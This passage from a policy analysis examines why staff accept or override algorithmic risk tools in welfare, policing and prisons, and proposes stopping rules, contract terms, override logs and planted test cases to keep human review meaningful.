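A randomised trial in Colorado had a much better result. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) followed 4,681 children reported to a county's child protection service between November 2020 and March 2022. For a random half of households, the teams that decided whom to investigate could look up a score for the child's risk of going into foster care. They were free to ignore it without penalty. Their notes show that they looked at the score in at least 73% of these decisions.

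Children in households where the score was available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams seem to have chosen better among the families they could visit. They did not investigate more families or simply send investigators to the children with the highest scores.

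The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have done alone, and concluded that staff with the tool probably did better. The score relied mainly on a family's history and left out the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. About five people discussed each case and had to agree unanimously, which may have filtered out one person's hunches.

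Swedish caseworkers met their jobseekers too, so extra information does not guarantee good overrides. The Colorado teams had the advantage of knowing exactly what the score left out. They could also ignore it freely during the trial, before the county had given the tool to everyone. After the trial, staff could use it for all the children reported to them. If the county kept similar notes, researchers could run a simple first test of the commitment explanation by checking whether teams overrode the same scores less often once the tool was permanent.

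### Two Spanish tools and the 95% figure

Spanish police use VioGén, a statistical scoring system, to assess the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will suffer it again. Officers accept its score 95% of the time, according to an often-quoted figure. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm auditor Eticas, takes that figure from a 2014 study. Officials were still giving about the same figure a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced major changes in January 2025, so the figure describes the old system.

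AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that officers can raise a score if they think the risk is higher. If they cannot also lower it, the 95% includes officers who thought a score was too high but could not change it.

Officers accepted low scores for some women who were later killed. The Star reports that a judicial review of 98 killings found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. This does not show how often officers should have intervened. If most women who report violence receive low scores, many of those killed will have had low scores even if the system ranks risk well. A fairer test would be to check whether the police files on those 55 women contained warning signs that the scores missed.

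Prisons in Catalonia report almost the same rate for RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* cites a justice department official who says that the result matches the decision of the staff who validate it "in 95% of cases, if not more". Academics and prison staff built RisCanvi for the administration without any private company, so high agreement can arise without a supplier's contract, though the department could still be attached to a tool it built.

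Validators can often agree with the tool without deferring to it. If the tool and a validator each independently rated 90% of prisoners as low risk and the rest as high risk, they would still agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. To find out how much validators defer, the department would need to record their own ratings before they see the tool's.

It is also hard to say how much trust RisCanvi deserves. According to AlgorithmWatch, an official report from 2014 found that the tool rated 77% of prisoners who reoffended as medium or high risk (its sensitivity) and 57% of those who did not as low risk (its specificity). It was wrong about at least 23% of prisoners, but validators could not have corrected all those errors because nobody knew who would reoffend. The department has since revised the tool, and told the newspaper Ara that an external audit in 2023 had found "robust predictive capacity".

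In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, however, Singh and Castillo (2026) developed models that were significantly more accurate than the one in use, although they were also simple scoring formulas. They used records of about 17,500 releases, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's current training data. Validators who see only one rating cannot know that a better formula would have given a different one.

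### Judges and doctors who keep overruling

Kentucky is a counterexample to the idea that people gradually stop resisting a tool. A law passed in 2011 required judges to consider a risk score when deciding on bail. It also made release without a cash payment the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, unless the judge gave a reason. Megan Stevenson (2018) found that releases rose slightly when judges first changed their decisions, but the increase faded as they drifted back towards their old habits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites this result in its discussion of human oversight.

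Having to give a reason evidently did not stop Kentucky's judges from overriding the score. They are elected, and a judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may have to answer to voters. No manager can set them a target for agreeing with the score. The case shows that a tool can lose influence over time when its users are independent, but it is weaker evidence about caseworkers whose employer controls their workload and appraisals.

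Doctors dismiss automatic warnings even more freely. When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination. These systems mostly apply fixed rules, and hospitals bought some and built others. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode 53% of 157,483 alerts for outpatients. Reviewers judged only about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate.

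Hospitals spend heavily on record systems, yet doctors still dismiss the alerts, which is hard to explain if a large purchase alone makes staff comply. But alerts are a small part of what a hospital buys, and dismissing one does not threaten the case for the whole system. Dismissing an alert is also often easier than heeding it, since it can take only a click or two, while heeding it may mean choosing another drug. Caseworkers often face the reverse, with overriding a tool taking more effort than following it.

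### How the rival explanations compare

The main explanations differ in when they expect overrides to be rare.

| Explanation | When overrides should be rare | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the purchase | After the contract, more than in the pilot | No direct test | Allegheny staff kept overriding |
| Automation bias | From the first day, in pilots too | Experiments, including with current AI | Allegheny staff spotted many wrong scores |
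| Workload | When caseloads are high or correcting takes effort | Large experiment on effort | Mixed results on time pressure |
| Fear of blame | Where only overrides attract scrutiny | Hint from Allegheny's supervisor approval | Kentucky judges overrode despite having to give reasons |
| Loss of skill | After years of use, and among recruits | Study of colonoscopies | No long-term study of caseworkers |
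| Justified trust | When the tool is right, but not when it is wrong | Allegheny staff overrode selectively | Swedish staff overrode a tool that beat most of them |

Martínez Cristóbal, a legal scholar, argues that automation bias has led Spanish professionals to disregard their own judgement when they use VioGén and RisCanvi. High agreement with the tools does not prove this on its own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes a better measure from earlier research, which is how often people change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the tool's answer. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) used this measure in an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved the experts' performance overall, but they changed right answers to wrong ones 7% of the time.

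Automation bias therefore still seems to occur with current systems, but it cannot explain why advisers in Poland seldom changed the results of a profiling tool they criticised.

Workload may better explain why people who doubt a tool stop overriding it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. Eticas cites research suggesting that Spanish police officers become less willing to question VioGén as their workload grows. The effect of time pressure is less clear, and *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that it may depend on the task.

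The same experiment offers some support for a weaker version of the commitment explanation, because people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer errors. An organisation that has bought a tool will often promote it to staff. If this makes staff view the tool more favourably, they may check its output less even though nobody has threatened them. However, the experiment did not vary people's views of AI, so it cannot show that promotion would have this effect.

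Fear of blame can make staff more or less likely to override a tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias. They also describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing clerical errors. The judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient towards violent offenders, but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh. Judges who mainly feared criticism for being soft would have done the reverse, unless an official recommendation protected them from blame.

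The best recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could have contributed. The results suggest that skill can fade within months, which matters for any agency relying on experienced staff to catch a new tool's mistakes.

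Long experience of a tool could also give people good reason to trust it. The psychologist in charge of VioGén told ABC News that officers who are very experienced with the tool tend to trust its results. They may have learned that it is usually right, or they may have got out of the habit of forming their own view. Finding out which would require comparing how often experienced officers and newcomers correct wrong scores. In a user study by Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), support from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi made predictions more accurate, so relying on a tool can be sensible.

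The effort of overriding has the best experimental support among these explanations, and automation bias comes next. Commitment to a purchase has no direct support, but it could act through the other causes rather than as an alternative to them. For example, an agency that cuts posts to justify a purchase increases workload, and a manager who reviews only overrides creates fear of blame.

### A study that could separate the explanations

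An agency could test the effect of a purchase by introducing a tool in stages. It would sign a firm five-year contract for half the offices, chosen by lot, and run the other half as pilot sites, where it could cancel after a year. Staff would know their office's status and that chance had decided it, so they could not take the contract as a sign of the tool's quality. Every office would use the same version of the tool throughout the study.

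Researchers would then mix test cases with known answers into the ordinary workload and deliberately give some of them a wrong output. They would use invented or closed cases so that no real client could be harmed. Staff would need to agree in advance to receive test cases without knowing which ones they were. The main measures would be the share of planted errors that staff corrected and the share of right outputs that they changed to wrong ones.

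*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants from the US Military Academy and the general public classified aircraft before and after seeing advice that was sometimes wrong. Caseworkers could similarly record their own view of some test cases before seeing the tool's output. Researchers could then tell who had missed an error and who had noticed it but stayed silent. Repeating these cases without the tool every six months would show any loss of skill.

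The agency could also test the other two predictions. To test the role of the sponsor, it could randomly assign each office's override logs to either the executive who approved the tool or an independent team. To test whether managers' commitment matters, it could send every office the same accurate report of a fault halfway through the study. If commitment matters, overrides should rise less in the offices with a contract. Researchers should also record caseloads, targets and instructions from managers, because any effect of the contract would probably work through them.

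The study might need hundreds of offices to detect an effect. Suppose 60 offices each receive 50 planted errors, staff at pilot sites correct half of them, and 5% of the variation lies between offices. The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 9.5 percentage points between the two groups. Judging by the sunk cost experiments, the share corrected might fall from 50% to anywhere between 46% and 23%. Sixty offices would be enough to detect a fall to 23%, but detecting a fall to 46% would take about 340.

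Few agencies have that many offices, and procurement rules may not let them sign contracts by lottery. A less conclusive study could use records that some agencies already have to compare corrective overrides before and after a tool's sponsor leaves, in offices where the software, caseloads and rules stay the same. If corrective overrides rose across many such offices, with no similar rise where the sponsor stayed, that would be the first direct evidence that commitment to a purchase suppresses overrides.

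## Separating the decision to continue from the decision to buy

If staff correct more errors once a tool's sponsor has left, an agency could act without waiting for that by letting somebody else decide whether to keep the tool, or by buying it on terms that make it easier to end the contract. These remedies target managers and contracts rather than staff. Most of the evidence for them comes from bank loans, new products and unfinished software, so it applies to AI tools only by analogy.

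### New decision-makers

If someone new decides whether to keep a tool, they are not defending a purchase they approved. The best field evidence comes from banks, where an executive who approved a loan may be slow to admit that the borrower won't repay it. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior executives predicted how much the banks set aside for expected losses and how much bad debt they wrote off. The losses did not predict turnover, so it is unlikely that bad loans were simply driving executives out.

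New executives may also have a selfish reason to write off loans quickly, because their predecessors take the blame and later results look better. The banks may therefore have written off more without judging the loans any more accurately. The incoming head of an agency could scrap a useful tool for the same reason.

The prospect of being replaced can also lead people to hide bad news. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002), a study of commercial lending, found that closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker both reduced escalation, but that some lenders resisted downgrading their borrowers' risk ratings. If a downgrade leads to closer monitoring or to the lender losing the account, the lender has an obvious reason not to downgrade. An agency that sent in a reviewer whenever a tool had a bad quarter would give the tool's sponsor a similar reason to make bad quarters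 look good, for instance by discouraging overrides. Reviewing every tool on a fixed date would remove much of that temptation.

A newcomer may not decide better. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, gave a scenario to 123 employees with managerial experience at an engineering firm. In the scenario, the firm had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget pursuing a sale that a competitor would probably win. Participants could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000. Continuing was a poor bet because the expected return was $20,000. Some participants read that they had authorised the earlier spending themselves, and others that a predecessor had. The scenario also described the original decision as showing either good or poor judgement.

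| Share who chose to continue | Good judgement | Poor judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Own decision | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Predecessor's decision | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Replacing the decision-maker made continuing less likely only when the scenario praised the original decision. Barton and colleagues concluded that a firm might do better to keep the original manager and be blunt about disappointing results. However, participants had only been told that they had made the original decision, so they had little to justify. The wording of the options also changed along with the praise or criticism, so it is hard to tell which mattered. If the result carries over to agencies, a separate reviewer would be most useful where a tool's sponsor has already been praised for it.

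How an agency frames the original purchase may also matter. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented the first investment to some participants as a real option, which is a right but not a duty to invest more later. With this framing, people who had taken part in the first decision saw later bad news as more negative and more important, and escalated less, so it was better to keep the same decision-maker.

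A sensible compromise is for the sponsor to present the evidence and answer questions, while people who had no part in the purchase decide whether to keep the tool. They can then still draw on her knowledge of it. The compromise will fail if they report to her, or expect her to judge their projects next year.

### What made organisations stop

A newcomer who doubts a project may still let it continue. Peter Rawlins became chief executive of the London Stock Exchange in 1989 and inherited Taurus, a project to settle share trades electronically. *Cutting Your Losses* (Keil and Montealegre, 2000) reports that Rawlins said he had doubted the project from the start. Colleagues told him to leave it alone, and he did for about three years.

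An outside review did not help at first. In August 1991 the consultancy Coopers & Lybrand, one of whose partners was already overseeing the project, reported that Taurus was late but still feasible. By late 1992 the press and the securities industry openly doubted that Taurus would ever work, and Rawlins refused a request for more staff. He then hired a different firm, Andersen Consulting, which found that the design was still incomplete. He asked Coopers to check the finding so that the board could not dismiss it, and had his staff work out how the exchange would manage without Taurus. He also offered to take the blame. The exchange cancelled the project in March 1993, after spending more than £80m, and Rawlins resigned.

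Keil and Montealegre's other main case is the automated baggage system at Denver's new airport. In April 1994 the city invited reporters to a test, where they saw clothes and other belongings lying beneath the tracks. Delay was costing about $1m a day, which pushed the mayor to ask how to open the airport instead of how to finish the system. The city installed a manual system for most of the airport and called it a temporary backup, so officials did not have to admit the original decision had been a mistake. A faulty AI tool seldom fails so visibly, and the losses may fall on clients instead of the agency's budget. An agency would have to collect and publish evidence of those losses to create similar pressure.

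With AI tools, too, much of the documented pressure to stop has come from outside. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms used by companies and public bodies. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, mostly by choice but often after public criticism. Oregon's human services department had been piloting a child-welfare screening tool for four years when it decided to stop using it, two weeks after an Associated Press story about the tool. Organisations were less likely to abandon a system when they handled a complaint privately.

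Courts and regulators could force an unwilling organisation to stop using a tool, but this took much longer, often several years. After an algorithm cut people's home care in Idaho, their lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement. A remedy that relies on lawsuits will leave a faulty tool in use while the case continues.

The researchers who found the 24 abandoned systems looked for publicised harms and calls for abandonment, so they would have missed a tool that an agency quietly dropped because it was useless. Their figures therefore do not show that 60% of campaigns succeed, or that agencies stop only under outside pressure. In *Automating Public Services*, Joanna Redden and colleagues (2022) looked at 61 systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled, and found that agencies' own doubts about effectiveness were among the reasons.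 Dutch public bodies have also dropped many AI systems, which suggests that stopping can be routine.

### A stopping rule fixed before launch

An agency can create some of this pressure itself by adopting a stopping rule. The rule keeps a manager's commitment to the tool from affecting how she judges bad results, because she can no longer decide after seeing them how bad they must be for the agency to stop using it.

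In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested six ways of reducing escalation. Pala, Vriens and Vennix report in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* that three of them reduced investment after bad results. Participants invested less if they had set minimum targets beforehand, if the researchers had eased their worries about justifying themselves, or if they expected to be judged on how they made the decision. Writing out the advantages and disadvantages of each option did not help. Participants who expected to be judged on how their first investment turned out became more committed to it. An agency that appraises its chief AI officer on whether last year's purchases succeeded may therefore be encouraging escalation. It would do better to appraise her on whether she tested them properly and acted on the results.

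William Boulding and colleagues (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested five remedies on senior executives deciding whether to persist with a failing product. Better information made little difference, and neither did stopping rules that the executives set themselves at launch. The most effective remedies were a new decision-maker and a stopping rule imposed on the executives in advance. This fits poorly with Simonson and Staw's result, because their participants set their own minimum targets. Until somebody explains the difference, it is safer for someone other than the sponsor to write the rule.

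The measure also has to be clear. In a laboratory study by Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999), participants repeatedly decided how much to spend on marketing a software product. Those who had received ambiguous feedback early on increased their spending when the results turned bad, while those who had received clear feedback did not. A rule such as "The tool must deliver value for claimants" is weak because almost any result could satisfy it.

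The following sample rule is for an invented benefits office. Before the office had the tool, 10% of its decisions were wrong, and the target in the business case was 8%.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of final decisions that are wrong, in a random sample of 1,000 cases that auditors decide again without seeing the tool's output |
| Threshold | More than 10% |
| Date | 30 June, a year after launch, and every 30 June after that |
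| Person who must act | The head of internal audit, whom the rule identifies by name and who had no part in the purchase |
| Action | Suspend the tool within ten working days; only the agency's board can restore it, and it must publish its reasons |

The rule is much more reliable with a large sample. With 1,000 cases, a tool that gets the promised 8% of decisions wrong has only about a 1% chance of being suspended through bad luck, while a tool that gets 12% wrong would be suspended about 97% of the time. With 100 cases, the rule would wrongly suspend the first tool about 18% of the time and miss the second about a third of the time.

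Even a well-measured average can hide a serious fault. Suppose 5% of claims involve irregular earnings, and the office gets 60% of those wrong but only 6% of the rest. The overall error rate is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 6% = 8.7%, so the tool passes even though most people with irregular earnings get the wrong decision. The rule needs separate thresholds for groups the tool might treat badly. It should also let staff reports and override logs trigger an earlier check, since nobody can list every such group before launch.

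A determined agency can still get round the rule by postponing the date or changing the measure. Publishing the rule before launch would make this harder. The agency also needs a workable way to decide cases while the tool is off, or the head of internal audit will be under strong pressure not to act. If a few staff kept working without the tool, the agency would have a way to decide those cases and could also measure the error rate without it.

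### Terms to put in the contract

A paid pilot with no obligation to buy lets an agency learn about a tool before committing to it. It resembles the real option in Boulding, Guha and Staelin's experiments, so it might make even the sponsor more alert to bad news. Paying for the pilot matters because a supplier that works for free may expect a contract in return. The main danger is that the pilot never ends, as Oregon's four years suggest. The contract should therefore require the tool to be switched off on a set date unless the agency makes a new decision to buy it.

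During part of the pilot, staff can decide each case without seeing the tool's output, and auditors can later compare their decisions with it. This shows how accurate the tool is before anyone's income depends on it and before managers have a reason to discourage disagreement. Johnson and colleagues describe a similar test by outside critics in Missouri. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients, then used them to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect the patients' care. A trial in which staff don't see the output cannot show how they will behave when they do, so the agency still needs to check decisions after launch.

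Exit terms reduce switching costs, so the agency is less likely to renew a tool just because it is already integrated. They cannot bring back experienced staff who have left, but they should require the supplier to return the agency's data in a format that other systems can read, help with the move at a price agreed in advance, and keep the service running during the move. Untested terms may not work, so the agency should ask for a full copy of its data each year and check that it can open the files.

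An agency can also tie part of the fee to results, which gives the supplier a reason to find faults. But a supplier paid according to savings, or the share of outputs that staff accept, gains when staff stop overriding. naviHealth's offer to share savings with insurers created this kind of incentive. Tying payment to the audited error rate in final decisions is safer, because the supplier then benefits along with the client when an override corrects an error.

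Finally, the agency can let the contract end unless someone makes a fresh case for renewal. The case should rest on whether the agency would choose the tool today, given its measured results, its future price and the cost of leaving. The agency should decide long before the contract expires, to avoid a last-minute extension like Chicago's for ShotSpotter.

Official guidance covers some of these terms. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, tells American federal agencies to guard against dependence on one supplier, for example through contract terms on moving data and models elsewhere. Its companion, M-25-21, requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI if they cannot mitigate its risks, but lets each agency judge whether it can.

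The EU's model clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025, are a voluntary template that turns many of the AI Act's requirements into promises by the supplier. They leave matters such as payment, acceptance and liability to the rest of the contract, so a city that adopts them still has to write its own terms on the fee and on the results that would end the contract.

### A language model as reviewer

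An agency might ask a language model to review a renewal because the model has no career to protect. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* tested OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from April 2025, in 6,500 trials based on Staw's investment scenario. When the division chosen for the first investment did badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65m of the next $20m if the model had made that choice itself, and $5.18m if a predecessor had. Staw found the opposite in people, who gave more after their own failed choices.

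The results for the model as an adviser are less clear. When an executive proposed putting more money into a failing division, the model supported this in none of 500 trials. But it supported moving the money to the other division in only 12.6% of trials, which would mean it objected to almost any plan. Oddly, it supported moving money away from a successful division in 85.8% of trials. The paper sometimes describes these figures as support for the executive's plan and sometimes as support for escalation, so it is hard to know what they measure.

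The model was much less detached in other settings. When two copies had to agree as equals, they escalated in 249 of 251 trials, compared with 115 of 249 when one copy decided and the other advised. These figures should also be treated with caution, because the paper gives average allocations of 46% and 99% for the two groups but 49% overall, which is impossible for groups of nearly equal size. In the last experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, and it gave that division an average of 69% of a $50m budget. But the executive's share options depended on the division, so part of this could have been self-interest, and the experiment had no version without these pressures for comparison.

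Researchers would need to repeat the experiments with newer models, which are far more capable. For now, the results suggest that whether a model gives detached advice depends on how people present the question. A sponsor who writes the prompt could get the answer she wants by describing the tool as central to the agency's reforms. The reviewer should write the prompt instead, leave out who bought the tool and what it cost, and check whether rewording it changes the advice. A model could then help look for gaps in the case for renewal, but it would have no information about errors that staff never reported, and it could not replace a named person who must answer for the decision.

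### What the remedies cost

*Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, points out that outside oversight and divided responsibility take substantial resources and have adverse effects. An outside reviewer may not know that a tool's errors rose because the law changed in March, or that a low-scoring pilot office had lost half its staff. She may recommend stopping for the wrong reason, or trust the sponsor's explanation because she cannot check it. Giving her time with front-line staff without the sponsor present would reduce both risks.

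Checking decisions takes time too. If auditors need half an hour for each of the 1,000 cases in the model rule, the annual review takes 500 hours. A tool that saves 20 minutes per decision has to be used on 1,500 decisions to save that much time. The review would use a small share of the time saved at a national benefits agency but could use all of it in a small council, which might do better to share a reviewer with neighbouring councils.

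A small council could save money by checking fewer cases, but would risk suspending good tools. With a sample of 100 cases, a good tool would have a more than 60% chance of being wrongly suspended under the model rule at least once in five annual reviews. With 1,000 cases, the chance is about 5%. An agency that can afford only small samples could respond to a bad result by checking more cases, and suspend the tool only if the larger sample confirms it. The tool would stay in use in the meantime, so this approach suits slow administrative errors better than decisions that could put someone in danger.

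Simpler aids may also help. Pala and colleagues asked business students to support a supermarket strategy and then told them it was failing. Students with no aid then invested an average of about €624,000 out of a possible €1m. Those given a list of factors to consider invested €489,000, and those given a diagram of how the factors affected one another invested €433,000. Only the diagram's effect was clearly significant, and the two aids did not differ detectably. A checklist costs almost nothing, but the sponsor can ignore it, so it is a poor substitute for having someone else make the decision.

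Suppliers will probably charge more for bearing risk. Suppose a supplier wants £1m a year and the agency makes £200,000 of the fee depend on passing the audit. If the supplier thinks it has an 80% chance of passing, it has to raise the full fee to £1.04m to expect the same income. If it thinks the chance is only 50%, it has to ask for £1.1m. The full fee rises in both cases, but a supplier with more confidence in its tool can bid lower. Small suppliers may be unable to risk about a fifth of the fee, however good their tools are, and could drop out. An agency can find out what the terms cost by asking each bidder for two prices, one with them and one without.

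## Making overrides and objections safer for staff

Even when an agency has negotiated a good contract, its staff may need only one click to accept a wrong output but ten minutes and a supervisor's approval to correct it. Fixing that means changing the screen, the rules or where complaints are sent. Hardly anyone has tested such changes in a public agency, and some could increase bad overrides as well as good ones.

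### Asking for reasons on both sides

If staff have to explain their overrides but not their acceptances, accepting is the easier choice. The obvious remedy is a screen that treats both choices alike. It shows "accept" and "override" as buttons of the same size, highlights neither, and asks staff which facts in the case support their decision, whichever they choose.

If staff had to write a reason for every decision, they would soon start pasting in a stock sentence. At two minutes each, an office that decides 1,000 cases a month would also spend about 33 hours on reasons. It would take less time to have staff pick a short reason code when they make each decision, and have the software later draw 5% of the month's decisions at random for the caseworker to explain to a reviewer. That comes to 50 explanations, or less than two hours of typing.

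The sample must give accepted and overridden outputs the same chance of review. If staff accept 970 outputs and override 30, and the reviewer has time for 60 cases, looking at 30 of each gives an override a 100% chance of review and an acceptance a 3% chance. A random 6% of all decisions would include about 58 acceptances and two overrides. Two are too few to show whether overrides are good decisions, so the agency may still want to read all 30. It can do that fairly if whoever reads the extra overrides doesn't see staff names and nothing they find goes into an appraisal.

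An agency could also change the screen so that it asks caseworkers for their own view before showing them the output. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several designs that made people think before relying on AI advice, including this one. Participants who used these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who just saw an explanation with it, but they liked the most effective designs least. An agency could limit the annoyance by asking for the caseworker's view first in only one case in ten.

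### Whether accountability makes people check

Asking staff for reasons helps only if people check more carefully when they may have to explain themselves. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) tested this in a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Participants made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for speed did not have the same benefit, so offices that count only closed cases may not see this improvement.

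It also matters who asks staff to explain their decisions. In a 1999 review of the research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thought when people know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves to someone who cares about accuracy and whose opinion they don't know. If they know that person's opinion, they tend to shift towards it. A caseworker who has to explain her decisions to the tool's sponsor may therefore agree with the tool more often, so the reviewer should come from another team.

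Financial pressure has had weaker effects. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers first answered alone, then saw an AI prediction that was wrong about half the time, and then gave a final answer. Some expected a fixed payment, while others expected to lose part of a bonus for each mistake (80 cents of $2 on high-stakes reviews and 10 cents of $1 on low-stakes ones).

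Among the 85 people in the first experiment, those facing high stakes were more likely than those on fixed pay to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, though the effect was tiny. They were no better at resisting wrong advice, and on low-stakes reviews the bonus group resisted it less than the fixed-pay group did. Accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the bonus. In a second experiment with 76 people, the software also highlighted the words behind its prediction, and the bonus again did not help people resist wrong advice.

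Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure leads people to use AI advice more appropriately, but their participants did no better than chance, so they had little knowledge to base an override on, whereas experienced caseworkers have more. The pressure of losing a bonus also differs from the pressure of explaining a decision to a colleague. These studies give an agency more reason to ask staff for explanations than to fine them for mistakes.

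### What an override log should record

A useful log covers every decision, because one that lists only overrides would miss the errors that staff accepted.

| Field | What the office records |
|---|---|
| Output | The tool's recommendation and the software version |
| Decision | What the caseworker decided, including acceptances |
| Reason | A short code such as "irregular earnings", with optional notes |
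| Later outcome | The result of any appeal or audit, or what happened to the client |

Someone outside the sponsoring team, such as an internal auditor, should read the log every month and have the power to open an investigation. The trigger can be a simple count, such as ten or more overrides citing the same reason code in a month. Suppose staff normally cite irregular earnings in an average of four overrides a month. If overrides occur independently, chance alone would lead to an investigation in under 1% of months. An office with 20 codes as common as this one would have about two false alarms a year. A fault that tripled the overrides would trigger an investigation in about three months out of four, but one that doubled them would do so in only 28% of months. The auditor therefore also needs to look at trends over several months.

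According to the European Commission's published text, Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require organisations using high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. That is too short for many purposes. Allegheny County's tool makes two-year predictions, so an agency that deleted such logs after six months could never compare the predictions with the outcomes. Automatic logs may also leave out a caseworker's reason for overriding the tool.

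A detailed log can easily become a surveillance tool. Electronic monitoring was one of the pressures on Poland's employment advisers, and Australia's health department planned to use its records to find aged-care assessors who had broken the ban on overrides. An agency can reduce the danger by giving auditors office totals without names and releasing a name only when someone suspects misconduct, although in an office of three people everyone will still know who made the overrides.

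Managers can also turn the override rate in the log into a target. naviHealth's alleged 1% limit discouraged departures from the tool, but a manager who wanted to look open-minded could also do harm by requiring staff to override 5% of outputs. Pokharel and colleagues found that departures from the usual rule varied with the day of the week and the number of free housing places. A fixed target would reward or punish staff for these variations, regardless of how good their decisions were.

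### Planted test cases

An override log is least informative when staff have stopped overriding. To test whether airport screeners are still checking, software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screeners notice them. An agency could likewise mix planted test cases into the ordinary workload routinely, rather than only for a study.

The share of planted errors that staff correct is similar to the measure Haduong and Smith used for resisting bad advice. Someone who overrode every output would score perfectly on it, so the agency also has to count the correct outputs that staff changed.

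The results can be used to judge an office but rarely a single caseworker, who receives too few planted errors for a reliable estimate. An office that corrects 120 of 200 planted errors in a year probably has a true correction rate between 53% and 67%. For a caseworker who corrects six out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

Planting errors may also change how carefully people look. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to search for tools among other objects in images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Staff may therefore miss more errors as an AI tool improves and its errors become rarer. A week with many planted errors could make staff look more alert than they normally are, so it is better to plant a few throughout the year. The agency should tell staff that test cases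 exist and make sure that none leads to a real payment or penalty.

### The authority to decide and the time to do it

Where the law forbids staff to change an AI tool's result, they need a legal power to substitute their own decision, like the one Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended for aged-care delegates. Without that power, requiring the same paperwork for accepting and overriding a result does not help them.

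The EU's AI Act partly addresses this. Article 14 requires that high-risk systems enable overseers to override them, understand their limitations, interpret their output and stay aware of automation bias, according to the European Commission's text. It sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, not for other uses such as benefits scoring. Two people must separately confirm a biometric match, with possible exceptions for police and border work.

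Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to give overseers authority and support, but leaves them free to organise their own resources. An agency might name three people at head office as its overseers, allow them two minutes a case and give caseworkers no power to override. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that was enough. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so Poland's points formula and a tool like Australia's aged-care algorithm would probably fall outside the Act.

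The 2026 amendments postponed both articles without otherwise changing them. The regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, in addition to the December 2027 date for stand-alone systems. High-risk systems meant for public authorities and already in use when the duties begin have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly before then. An agency that starts using a benefits tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid these duties for more than two and a half years. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives businesses time to apply technical standards, many of which are still being developed.

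The amendments also softened a broader duty to train staff. Employers must support their employees' understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

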